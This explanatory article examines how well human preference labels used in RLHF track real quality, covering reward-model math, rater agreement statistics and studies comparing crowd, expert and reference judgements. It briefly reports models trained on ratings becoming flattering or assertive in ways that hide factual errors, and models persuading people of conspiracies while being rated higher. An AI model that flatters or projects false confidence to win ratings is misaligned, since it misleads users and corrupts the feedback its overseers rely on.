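# How well human preference ratings track the quality of AI outputs

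## What a preference label is and how it can be checked

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one AI output is better than another, or a person's score for a single output. AI companies and researchers collect these labels in bulk from paid raters and ordinary users. They use them to rank models by how often people prefer their answers, and to train a model by adjusting it until it produces answers that people prefer. In both cases, they assume that people's preferences are a fair guide to quality.

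That assumption can be tested wherever there is a *reference standard*, a second measure of quality that does not depend on the raters. Examples include a known answer, a suite of tests that a program must pass, a panel of experts, and how an idea later fares. It is easy to misread a comparison between ratings and a reference standard without some understanding of how labels are produced and what kinds of error they contain.

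### From a rater's screen into a model

To produce a preference label, a rater reads a question, such as whether two common painkillers are safe together, and two answers to it, then marks the better answer. Many rating screens offer a scale instead of a simple choice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that doesn't allow ties. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. Labels also don't record the rater's reason, so a rater who chose an answer because it was right and one who chose it because it was pleasant to read leave the same label. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only the better of those on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

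A reward model then learns from the labels to predict which output people would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. Contractors from a team of about 40 ranked four to nine answers to each prompt (a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs), and the training set covered some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then removed the final layer of a language model, which turns its calculations into words, and trained the rest to output a single number for any prompt and answer.

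The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in statistics, connects those numbers to the labels. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During training, each prediction gets a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. For a prediction of 73% for A, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs.

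The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against treating it as an absolute measuring device. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions behind the formula, namely that preferences are never circular, that a single number captures them, and that labels do not depend on which rater gave them. Real labels often violate these assumptions. The single-number assumption matters most for measuring quality, because it puts accuracy, tone and length on one scale, with weights implied by the raters' choices.

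Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the last step. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model slightly towards answers like those that scored well. This repeats over thousands of prompts, and no person labels the new answers. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the language model's outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training.

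RLHF trains a model to write outputs that score highly on a reward model, which predicts what raters prefer. These predictions can be fairly good. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched the choices of labelers they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, while the labelers themselves agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But the reward model also learns any bias the raters share, and further training can amplify it, as OpenAI found in 2025 with a flattering version of GPT-4o.

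### Reliability and validity

Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how consistently raters judge the same item. Validity is how well ratings measure the quality people assume they measure.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports unreliable ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. In a fifth of cases where one person had scored two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In an extreme case, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot greeted the user back.

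Asking raters the same question twice catches inconsistent answers, but it does not catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant advice that the user can act on. Ghafouri and colleagues note that such a rater may look highly reliable, because the answers reflect a real and stable preference about the wrong thing.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first RLHF experiments on language models, used labelers from Scale AI. The researchers agreed with the labelers' choices between summaries only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They called it "perilous" to have the same labelers evaluate the finished model, because high ratings would show that the model matched the labelers' preferences but not whether those preferences captured anything that mattered. Stiennon and colleagues later reported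 that the labelers thought the model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its flaw is that raters who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) gives the formula as

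κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. To get p_e, multiply the two raters' frequencies for each label and add up the products. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If each picked the left-hand answer in half the pairs, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.45, which counts as "moderate" on the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and that many researchers still use. Now take two raters who each accept 90% of answers as correct and who agree on 85% of them. The percentage looks better. But chance agreement is 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.17.

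Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance, and it works with any number of raters, graded scales as well as yes-or-no labels, and missing ratings. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For both kappa and alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) cautions that the values shift with the balance of labels and the number of raters, so kappas from different tasks are not directly comparable.

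Many studies average several raters, and Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that the reliability of that average is then the figure to report alongside the single-rater one. The Spearman–Brown formula gives it:

R_k = kR_1 / (1 + (k − 1)R_1)

Here R_1 is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. With R_1 = 0.5, five raters reach 2.5/3, or 0.83. Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on real ratings. For each of 353 word pairs, they twice collected 13 judgements of how similar the two words are. Between the two rounds, single ratings had a reliability of 0.574 and averages of thirteen had 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from 0.574.

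Reliability also limits how closely ratings can correlate with any other measure. If the mean of five raters has a reliability of 0.83, stable differences between the items account for 83% of its variation, and the other 17% is noise that no reference standard could predict. Because a correlation is the square root of a share of variance, even a perfect measure of what the raters are responding to cannot be expected to correlate with their mean above √0.83, or about 0.91. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reports almost the same values for crowd workers (paid raters whose expertise in the subject is untested) scoring news summaries, with a reliability of about 0.49 for one worker and 0.83 for five, and a ceiling of 0.91 for the five-worker mean. For a single rater with R_1 = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.71, so a correlation of 0.6 with that rater's labels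 should be compared with 0.71 rather than 1.

The Spearman–Brown formula counts anything the raters have in common as signal. If every rater favours long answers, consistent differences in length raise R_k, the reliability of the average of k ratings, whether or not the longer answers are better. Narayanan's data include two panels that are each reliable but hardly correlate with each other.

### What more raters can fix

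The case for asking more people goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out the theorem's conditions. There are two options, one of them correct, and the voters are independent, equally competent and right more often than wrong. Under those conditions, the chance of a correct majority rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If five independent raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three (34.6%), four (25.9%) or five (7.8%) of them are right. With twenty-five such raters, the majority would be right 85% of the time.

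The raters' errors might not be independent. If none of the five can judge the facts, and all of them choose the more confident answer, which is correct in 60% of pairs, then each rater is still right 60% of the time. The majority is also right only 60% of the time, and a majority of five thousand would do no better. The raters agree on 100% of pairs, including the 40% where the more confident answer is wrong. This is *shared bias*, an error that most raters make in the same direction, so that adding raters does not remove it. The example is simplified but plausible, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data.

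Votes on real panels tend to be partly correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is equivalent to, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their votes. If γ is 0.25, five raters are equivalent to two and a half independent ones, and a group of any size is equivalent to fewer than four. Some developers replace human raters with language models, called LLM judges, whose votes can also be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine LLM judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

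*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why raters' errors overlap. It splits the error in a label into a part due to the item (an ambiguous sentence, a blurred image), a part due to the rater's lasting habits, and a part due to the moment, such as tiredness. Adding raters averages out errors due to the moment, and errors due to habits if the raters' habits differ, but not errors due to the item, which affect every rater. Stiennon and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Single labelers matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and a majority of three matched them 77% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given 81%. Pairs that were hard for everyone probably explain some of the shortfall.

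Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Random labeling errors largely cancel out when a reward model is trained on tens of thousands of pairs, but biases that labelers share remain, as they do when a panel labels the same pair.

Careless ratings can be skewed in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Excluding the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They did not show that the new verdicts produce a better reward model, but the result is evidence against the idea that inconsistency is harmless noise.

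### Four kinds of reference standard

Agreement statistics, however refined, cannot show whether preference labels are valid. Checking validity requires an outside measure, and every such measure has its own weakness.

Known answers and tests are the easiest checks to defend, because a sum has a correct result and a program either passes its tests or fails them. But answer keys contain mistakes, and Chew and colleagues cite research on mislabelled items that make benchmarks misleading. A test also covers only what its author thought to check. The larger problem is that many requests can't be checked in these ways. Among the requests that Ouyang and colleagues' customers sent, classification and question answering made up about 18%, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

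Where there is no answer key, a panel of experts can often judge instead, though their reliability also has limits. Stiennon and colleagues, judging summaries for their own project, agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, which is more encouraging if the discussion corrected mistakes than if some of them simply gave in.

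Preference labels can be checked against later outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a research idea works when somebody tries it. These outcomes don't depend on anyone's first impression, but they arrive late and reflect more than the quality of the idea, including the skill and money of whoever carried it out. An idea that nobody liked enough to pursue may never be tested.

Community reception, such as a scientific paper's citations or the attention it gets online, is plentiful and comes from many people. It is also the least independent of the four, since it consists largely of other people's preferences. If expert ratings and citation counts agree, the experts and the people citing the paper may have recognized the same quality in it, or a famous author's name may have influenced both groups.

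### When preference is part of the quality

For some outputs, no fact settles which is better. Lambert contrasts asking which of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that suits one user and strikes another as too long. Chew and colleagues' framework allows for such tasks by letting each rater have their own true label. A gap between ratings and a reference standard may then reflect a difference in taste, so it is more useful to ask whose taste the model has learned. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

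The quality of many answers depends on both taste and accuracy. Someone who asks about painkillers can reasonably prefer the warmer of two correct answers. If the warmer answer instead gives the wrong dose, the label still records what that person liked, but it is a poor guide to which answer is safe to follow.

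## Overall ratings compared with factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how much accuracy affects overall ratings. One group of crowd workers scored chatbot answers for overall quality, and a different group marked specific errors in the same answers. The researchers then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the overall score.

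### Two groups, one set of answers

The answers came from four language models available in 2023: MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Command, a commercial model from the AI company Cohere. Each model summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications and answered how-to questions. The researchers added the human-written texts from the same datasets, for a total of 900 outputs. The crowd workers were native English speakers recruited through the site Prolific. They saw two outputs at a time, and four workers judged each output.

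The first group gave scores from 1 to 5. Their instructions told them to imagine that they had sent the request themselves, and to use whatever criteria they thought important. The second group answered yes or no to ten questions about each output:

- Does it contain a factual error?
- Does it misstate something in the request, as when a summary changes a figure from the article? (The researchers call this inconsistency.)
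- Does it contradict itself?
- Does it repeat itself?
- Does it stray off topic?
- Does it ignore the requested format or length?
- Does it refuse a reasonable request?
- Does it pose as a person, or offer to do things a chatbot can't do?
- Does it contain mistakes in grammar or spelling?
- Is it harmful or offensive?

The researchers told raters to use Wikipedia or Google to check for factual errors. They paid 30 pence per pair of outputs for overall scores and 60 pence per pair for error marks, and median pay came to over £13 an hour. At that rate, the typical scorer spent less than a minute and a half on each pair, and the typical error marker spent less than three minutes, including any searching.

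Most raters were paying attention. The researchers sometimes included an answer to a different request, and raters scored it below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. The people who marked errors also agreed fairly well with one another. Their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and lowest for factual errors, at 0.64. These figures use Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that is more reliable than kappa when nearly all labels are the same.

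### What each error cost

The researchers fitted a linear model to the two sets of judgements:

score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here b is the predicted score of an output with no errors. Each e is 1 if the output has that type of error and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. The weights come from lasso regression, which penalizes their total size so that weak ones drop to exactly zero.

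Six of the ten error types had some weight in the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it by much less. The four types with no weight were also the rarest, and Hosking and colleagues did not conclude that raters are indifferent to harm or bad grammar.

They were right not to, because the method could hardly have detected a rare error. In the usual form of lasso, the penalty shrinks the weight of an error found in a share p of outputs by roughly α/(p(1 − p)) points, where α is the strength of the penalty. The researchers set α at 0.01, so for an error in 1% of outputs the reduction is 0.01/0.0099, or about one point. Such an error could lower the rating by a full point on a five-point scale and still get a weight of zero.

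The same arithmetic makes the result for factual errors more convincing. Crowd workers marked refusals in about 2% of outputs and factual errors in about 6%, so the penalty reduced the weight of refusals by about half a point and the weight of factual errors by less than a fifth of a point. Even after this larger reduction, refusals had a much larger weight than factual errors.

The reason factual errors lowered the overall ratings so little is less clear. The scorers may have noticed the errors and not minded much, or they may never have noticed them. The error marks may also have been poor. If the second group missed many errors, the regression compared outputs with marked errors against a pool that contained unmarked ones, which shrinks the estimated weight.

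One of the attention checks suggests a bias in the other direction. Raters marked more factual errors in an answer when it appeared under the wrong request, even though the request doesn't affect whether an answer is factually correct and the instructions said to ignore it when judging facts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and then find errors to match it. If so, some marks for factual error reflect a general dislike of the answer, which would inflate the weight of factual errors.

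### How confident wording hides errors

The second experiment tested whether style affects the error marks themselves. The researchers placed a hidden instruction before each request, except in a baseline condition. In one pair of instructions, they told the model to answer either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". In a second pair, they asked for either short, simple words, as if to a child, or long words and technical terms, as if from an expert.

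The researchers dropped the human-written texts and added Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. This gave 1,500 new outputs. One group of crowd workers scored the outputs for overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

A model told to sound confident could also make more false statements, so a difference in the crowd's marks would not by itself show bias. The researchers therefore carefully marked 300 of the outputs themselves as a reference standard. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group marked an error, excluding refusals.

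| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

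When the model was given no instruction about style, the crowd reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers. The crowd reported two thirds fewer errors in the confident outputs than in the hesitant ones, while the researchers reported twice as many. Choosing a style by the crowd's error counts would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one.

These figures also give a rough minimum for the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Even if every error the crowd marked was real, the crowd would still have accepted about 43% of the factually wrong outputs in the hesitant style, 79% in the baseline and 91% in the confident style. Complex language affected how often the crowd marked factual errors much less than confidence did.

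The crowd marked repetition in 1.2% of the confident outputs, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Readers can spot repetition without looking anything up, so the effort of checking facts doesn't explain this gap. Confident writing seems to make people read less critically in general, which fits the idea that a first impression affects the later marks.

The researchers' percentages correspond to only about 60 outputs per instruction. Their 24.6% fits 14 outputs out of 57, and their 12.5% fits 6 out of 48, so the apparent rise in real errors could be chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers on confident outputs is much harder to explain by chance, since at the crowd's rate 57 outputs would contain about one error. The researchers also knew what they expected to find, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

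The hesitant instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but it can't explain why the crowd reported more.

### Does training on ratings make models more assertive?

If raters trust confident answers more, a model trained on their ratings might learn to sound confident. Across the outputs, ratings of overall quality correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68) and less strongly with complexity (0.53). Raters also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. But the correlation with assertiveness doesn't show which rating influenced the other. In addition, the assertiveness ratings measured how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and people may find an answer persuasive because it is good.

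For more direct evidence, Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 with the larger Command model. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores, while Meta had gone further and trained Llama 2 with RLHF. Llama 2 came across as more assertive than Command at the same level of rated quality.

Llama 2's style also changed more with the instructions. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the baseline response included a warning that making it at home might be illegal and a suggestion to look for alternatives. When instructed to sound confident, the same model wrote that it was "delighted" to help and began listing ingredients.

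This evidence is preliminary, as the researchers say. The two models differ in size, maker and training data, so RLHF is only one possible cause of the difference in style. Both companies also used human preferences in some form. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose model looked more modest in the comparison. A better test, which the researchers leave to future work, would train copies of one base model with and without RLHF.

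Command's results suggest that answers don't have to sound confident for raters to score them highly. In the second experiment, Command had the highest average quality score of the five models (3.72, compared with 3.52 for Llama 2), and its answers were less assertive at a given score.

### Liking an answer and checking it

The overall score did respond to most of the common error types, and Hosking and colleagues describe its coverage as fairly good. Raters were asked how happy they would be with a response, and nobody had asked them to check facts, so it is a little unfair to mark them down for not doing so.

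There is evidence that what people are asked to look for affects their ratings. The people who marked errors also gave each output an overall score afterwards, and their scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely than the scores of people who only rated quality. In an experiment with 419 people, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed some participants a warning that AI answers might be inaccurate. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of false answers but barely changed that of genuine ones, so it seems to have made people more discerning rather than more suspicious of every answer.

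This reply works well for the first experiment but badly for the second. The crowd raters whose figures appear in the table had instructions to check facts and received double pay, yet they reported only a fraction of the errors. A developer who wants labels that reflect accuracy should ask about accuracy, but asking isn't enough if the raters have three minutes and no special knowledge. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained raters with better incentives, or several raters per item and more careful ways of combining their votes. The second suggestion looks weaker, since confident wording appears to push most raters in the same direction.

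### Medical advice

The same problem is worth looking for in medicine, where readers usually can't check an answer and a mistake can do real damage. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 non-experts evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers. A language model wrote the rest, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy.

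Participants rated the model's high-accuracy answers above the doctors' answers, so their ratings reflected quality to some extent. But they found the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors', and said they would be inclined to act on these low-accuracy answers. Training a model on such ratings would do little to make it more likely to produce answers like the doctors' than poor answers of its own.

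Even trained physicians can be misled by errors in AI outputs. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The physicians were diagnosing cases rather than rating answers, but a physician who acts on a bad suggestion would probably not have marked it as wrong.

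### Newer models and rarer errors

Recent experiments have found that friendliness has a similar effect to confidence. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people fact-checking tools alongside a chatbot and found that a warm tone made them more likely to agree with its wrong answers. Use of the tools depended mostly on the person, as some participants always checked and others never did. A panel of raters will probably include both kinds of people, and if most raters never check, a majority vote will favor answers written in whatever tone they find convincing.

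*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar into conversational style. The more conversational the chatbot, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A website for verifying the answers made them more skeptical.

A developer who keeps only the labels that raters feel confident about could keep the wrong ones. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news article from July 2026, describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts. Those given wrong advice by an AI answered correctly a third as often and were more than twice as sure that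 they were right.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on current models. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Participants rated the model arguing for the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one arguing against it. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to give higher scores to the misleading side.

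The researchers asked the models to deceive people. Telling the models to provide only accurate information made them far less persuasive when arguing for conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people, but they show that people can rate a modern model more highly for misleading them.

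Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that accuracy is improving, although polished answers still encourage people to assume they are correct. As ordinary errors become less common, accuracy becomes harder to measure with ratings. Suppose one model makes a factual error in 2% of its answers and another in 1%, and raters catch one error in five, as in the baseline of Hosking and colleagues' second experiment. The raters would report errors in 0.4% and 0.2% of answers. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting that difference would take about 12,000 answers from each model, compared with about 2,300 if the raters caught every error. A difference in tone is visible in every answer, so a few hundred ratings might be enough to detect it.

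## Crowd workers and experts rating the same outputs

The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. An obvious remedy is to hire raters who know more, but most datasets can't show whether this helps because they contain ratings from only one kind of rater. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate LLM judges and found that only *SummEval* (2020), a collection of scored news summaries, allowed a detailed comparison between two groups rating the same items.

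### The SummEval panels

The researchers behind SummEval took 100 news articles and the summaries that 16 systems had written of each one, 1,600 summaries in all. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence, or whether the sentences form an organized whole
- consistency, or whether the article supports everything in the summary
- fluency, or whether the individual sentences are well written
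- relevance, or whether the summary picks out the important content

The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, and they earned about $12 an hour. The three experts had a background in automatic summarization rather than in editing or journalism. Two had written academic papers on it, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis.

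Narayanan reports correlations between the two panels' average scores of only 0.006 for consistency, 0.040 for coherence, 0.052 for fluency and 0.072 for relevance. Noisy ratings can't explain correlations this low. For coherence, the reliability was 0.79 for the experts' average and 0.83 for the crowd's, so two panels responding to the same quality could reach a correlation of about √(0.79 × 0.83), or 0.81.

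One summary had unclear pronouns and factual mistakes, and the experts marked it down but the crowd workers did not. Another was accurate but repetitive. The experts gave it a low score for fluency, while the crowd workers treated the repetition as a factual problem.

The panels also followed different procedures. After one round of scoring, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.49). The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, this time seeing one another's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. The crowd workers had no second round. The procedure may therefore explain some of the difference between the panels, although reviewing a minority of scores seems unlikely to have eliminated a strong correlation.

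### What the crowd's scores varied with

To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan measured how much of the variation in its scores was associated with the system that wrote the summary and how much with the source article. For systems, the statistic, η² (eta squared), is the variation between the 16 systems' average scores divided by the total variation in scores. Even random scores would give an η² of about 15/1,599 (0.9%) for 16 systems and 99/1,599 (6.2%) for 100 articles. The ranges below cover the four qualities.

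| Who scored | Variation that goes with the system | Variation that goes with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.6–1.2% | 10.9–15.5% |
| Experts | 17.9–33.9% | 5.4–23.2% |
| Largest LLM judge | 32.3–44.9% | 12.8–17.8% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The experts' scores differ from system to system, as they should if some systems summarize better than others. The crowd's scores differ between systems no more than random scores would, but they do vary with the article, so all 16 summaries of one article tended to score higher than all 16 of another. The workers may have been reacting to the article itself, such as how clear or interesting it was, though Narayanan does not identify the cause. Such scores are useless for ranking summarization systems, even if they are reliable.

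Differences between the source articles account for only a small part of the crowd workers' agreement. Most of it concerned particular summaries, and neither the experts' scores nor the length of the summaries predicts it. One possible explanation is that the crowd's scores were attached to the wrong summaries of the right article. The workers would then still appear to agree with one another, and their scores would still vary by article, but all differences between systems would vanish. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement statistics, but such a mix-up would not change them. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, and it would have to date from the original project, which also found a correlation close to zero.

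The data do not show which panel is right, because the summaries have no answer key. Narayanan also had six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, score the summaries. The largest version's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. From the smallest version to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the average correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05. The models and the experts could share a bias, so this agreement does not prove that the experts are right. But it does show that a reported correlation of 0.55 with "human ratings" means little unless the developer says which humans gave the ratings.

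Narayanan cites a precedent in machine translation, a 2021 study in which Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-examine translations that crowd workers had rated. The professionals ranked the translation systems substantially differently from the crowd workers.

### Opposite labels and an unchanged ranking

Experts and crowds agree much better in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six chatbot models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On another 14.4%, one group named a winner and the other called a tie.

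This restriction avoids the need to choose a rule for breaking ties when two raters disagree. Across the rules Jha tried on the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. The unanimous pairs are probably easier than the rest, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum.

Despite these reversals, the six models rank in the same order under the experts' labels and the crowd's labels. This can happen when reversals cancel out. For example, if models A and B are compared 1,000 times and switching from experts to crowd workers reverses 92 verdicts, 46 in A's favor and 46 in B's, each model's win rate stays the same.

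A reward model, however, learns from the content of the answers, not from the names of the models that wrote them. If the crowd workers chose the longer answer in most of the 92 reversed pairs, the reward model gets dozens of extra examples that teach it to prefer longer answers. Random labeling errors largely cancel out in training, so the harm depends on whether the two groups' tastes differ systematically. Jha did not train reward models on the two sets of labels, and presents the effect on training as a conjecture.

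The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Switching groups moved the models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points, and the change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two adjacent models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of the six models would have moved.

With ten models spread over the same range, neighbors would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighboring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is roughly 1 − 0.8⁹, or 0.87 (Jha's figure, without the rounding, is 0.86). This calculation treats the pairs as independent, which is only approximately true. It also counts every swap equally, though a swap between two nearly tied models would matter little to someone choosing between them.

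### Why these judges leaned towards the crowd

Jha also tested three LLM judges on MultiPref: two Qwen models and one Google Gemma model. All three matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, whereas the SummEval judge had matched the experts more often.

One reason may be that the SummEval crowd's scores did not indicate which system was better, so a competent judge had little to agree with, whereas MultiPref's crowd workers ranked the models in the same order as the experts. The instructions also differed, since Narayanan's judge received a written definition of each quality before scoring it, while MultiPref asks which answer is better overall. That broader question leaves more room for a preference for length or neat formatting to affect the choice.

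Jha suggests another explanation, that developers train open-weight models largely on crowd workers' preferences, so the models learn the crowd's tastes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judge that agreed more with the experts on SummEval was also an open-weight Qwen model.

The judges' lean towards the crowd may not need much explanation. It shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points on the measure Jha had chosen in advance as the main one, and for two of the three judges it could be chance. The judges also reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the two answers, and those that reversed least often also leaned least towards the crowd.

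### How often experts agree with one another

Replacing crowd workers with experts gives a better reference standard only if experts mostly agree. In MultiPref, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. In some of these pairs, one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie, but the figure is still high for experts, whose labels are supposed to be better.

It also casts doubt on how much of the 9.2% reversal rate comes from expertise. A second pair of experts would sometimes have contradicted the first, and MultiPref has too few raters per item to show how often. Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, gives some indication. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots, and both its creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. These experts were mostly graduate students, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*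 (2023). On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time, nearly the same rate as for experts and crowd workers in MultiPref.

Experts agreed more often in a project with stricter procedures. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 16 raters with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Before starting, the raters practiced on 20 pairs and had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of them. Three raters then judged each of 5,651 pairs and had to pick a winner. Two raters agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed 57.8% of the time.

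Agreement varied by subject. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. This fits the idea that experts agree more where there are facts to check. Agreement was only moderate even in law. The researchers had made the task harder by discarding weak reports and keeping the two best for each question. The raters were also well-educated readers who did not necessarily specialize in the report's subject.

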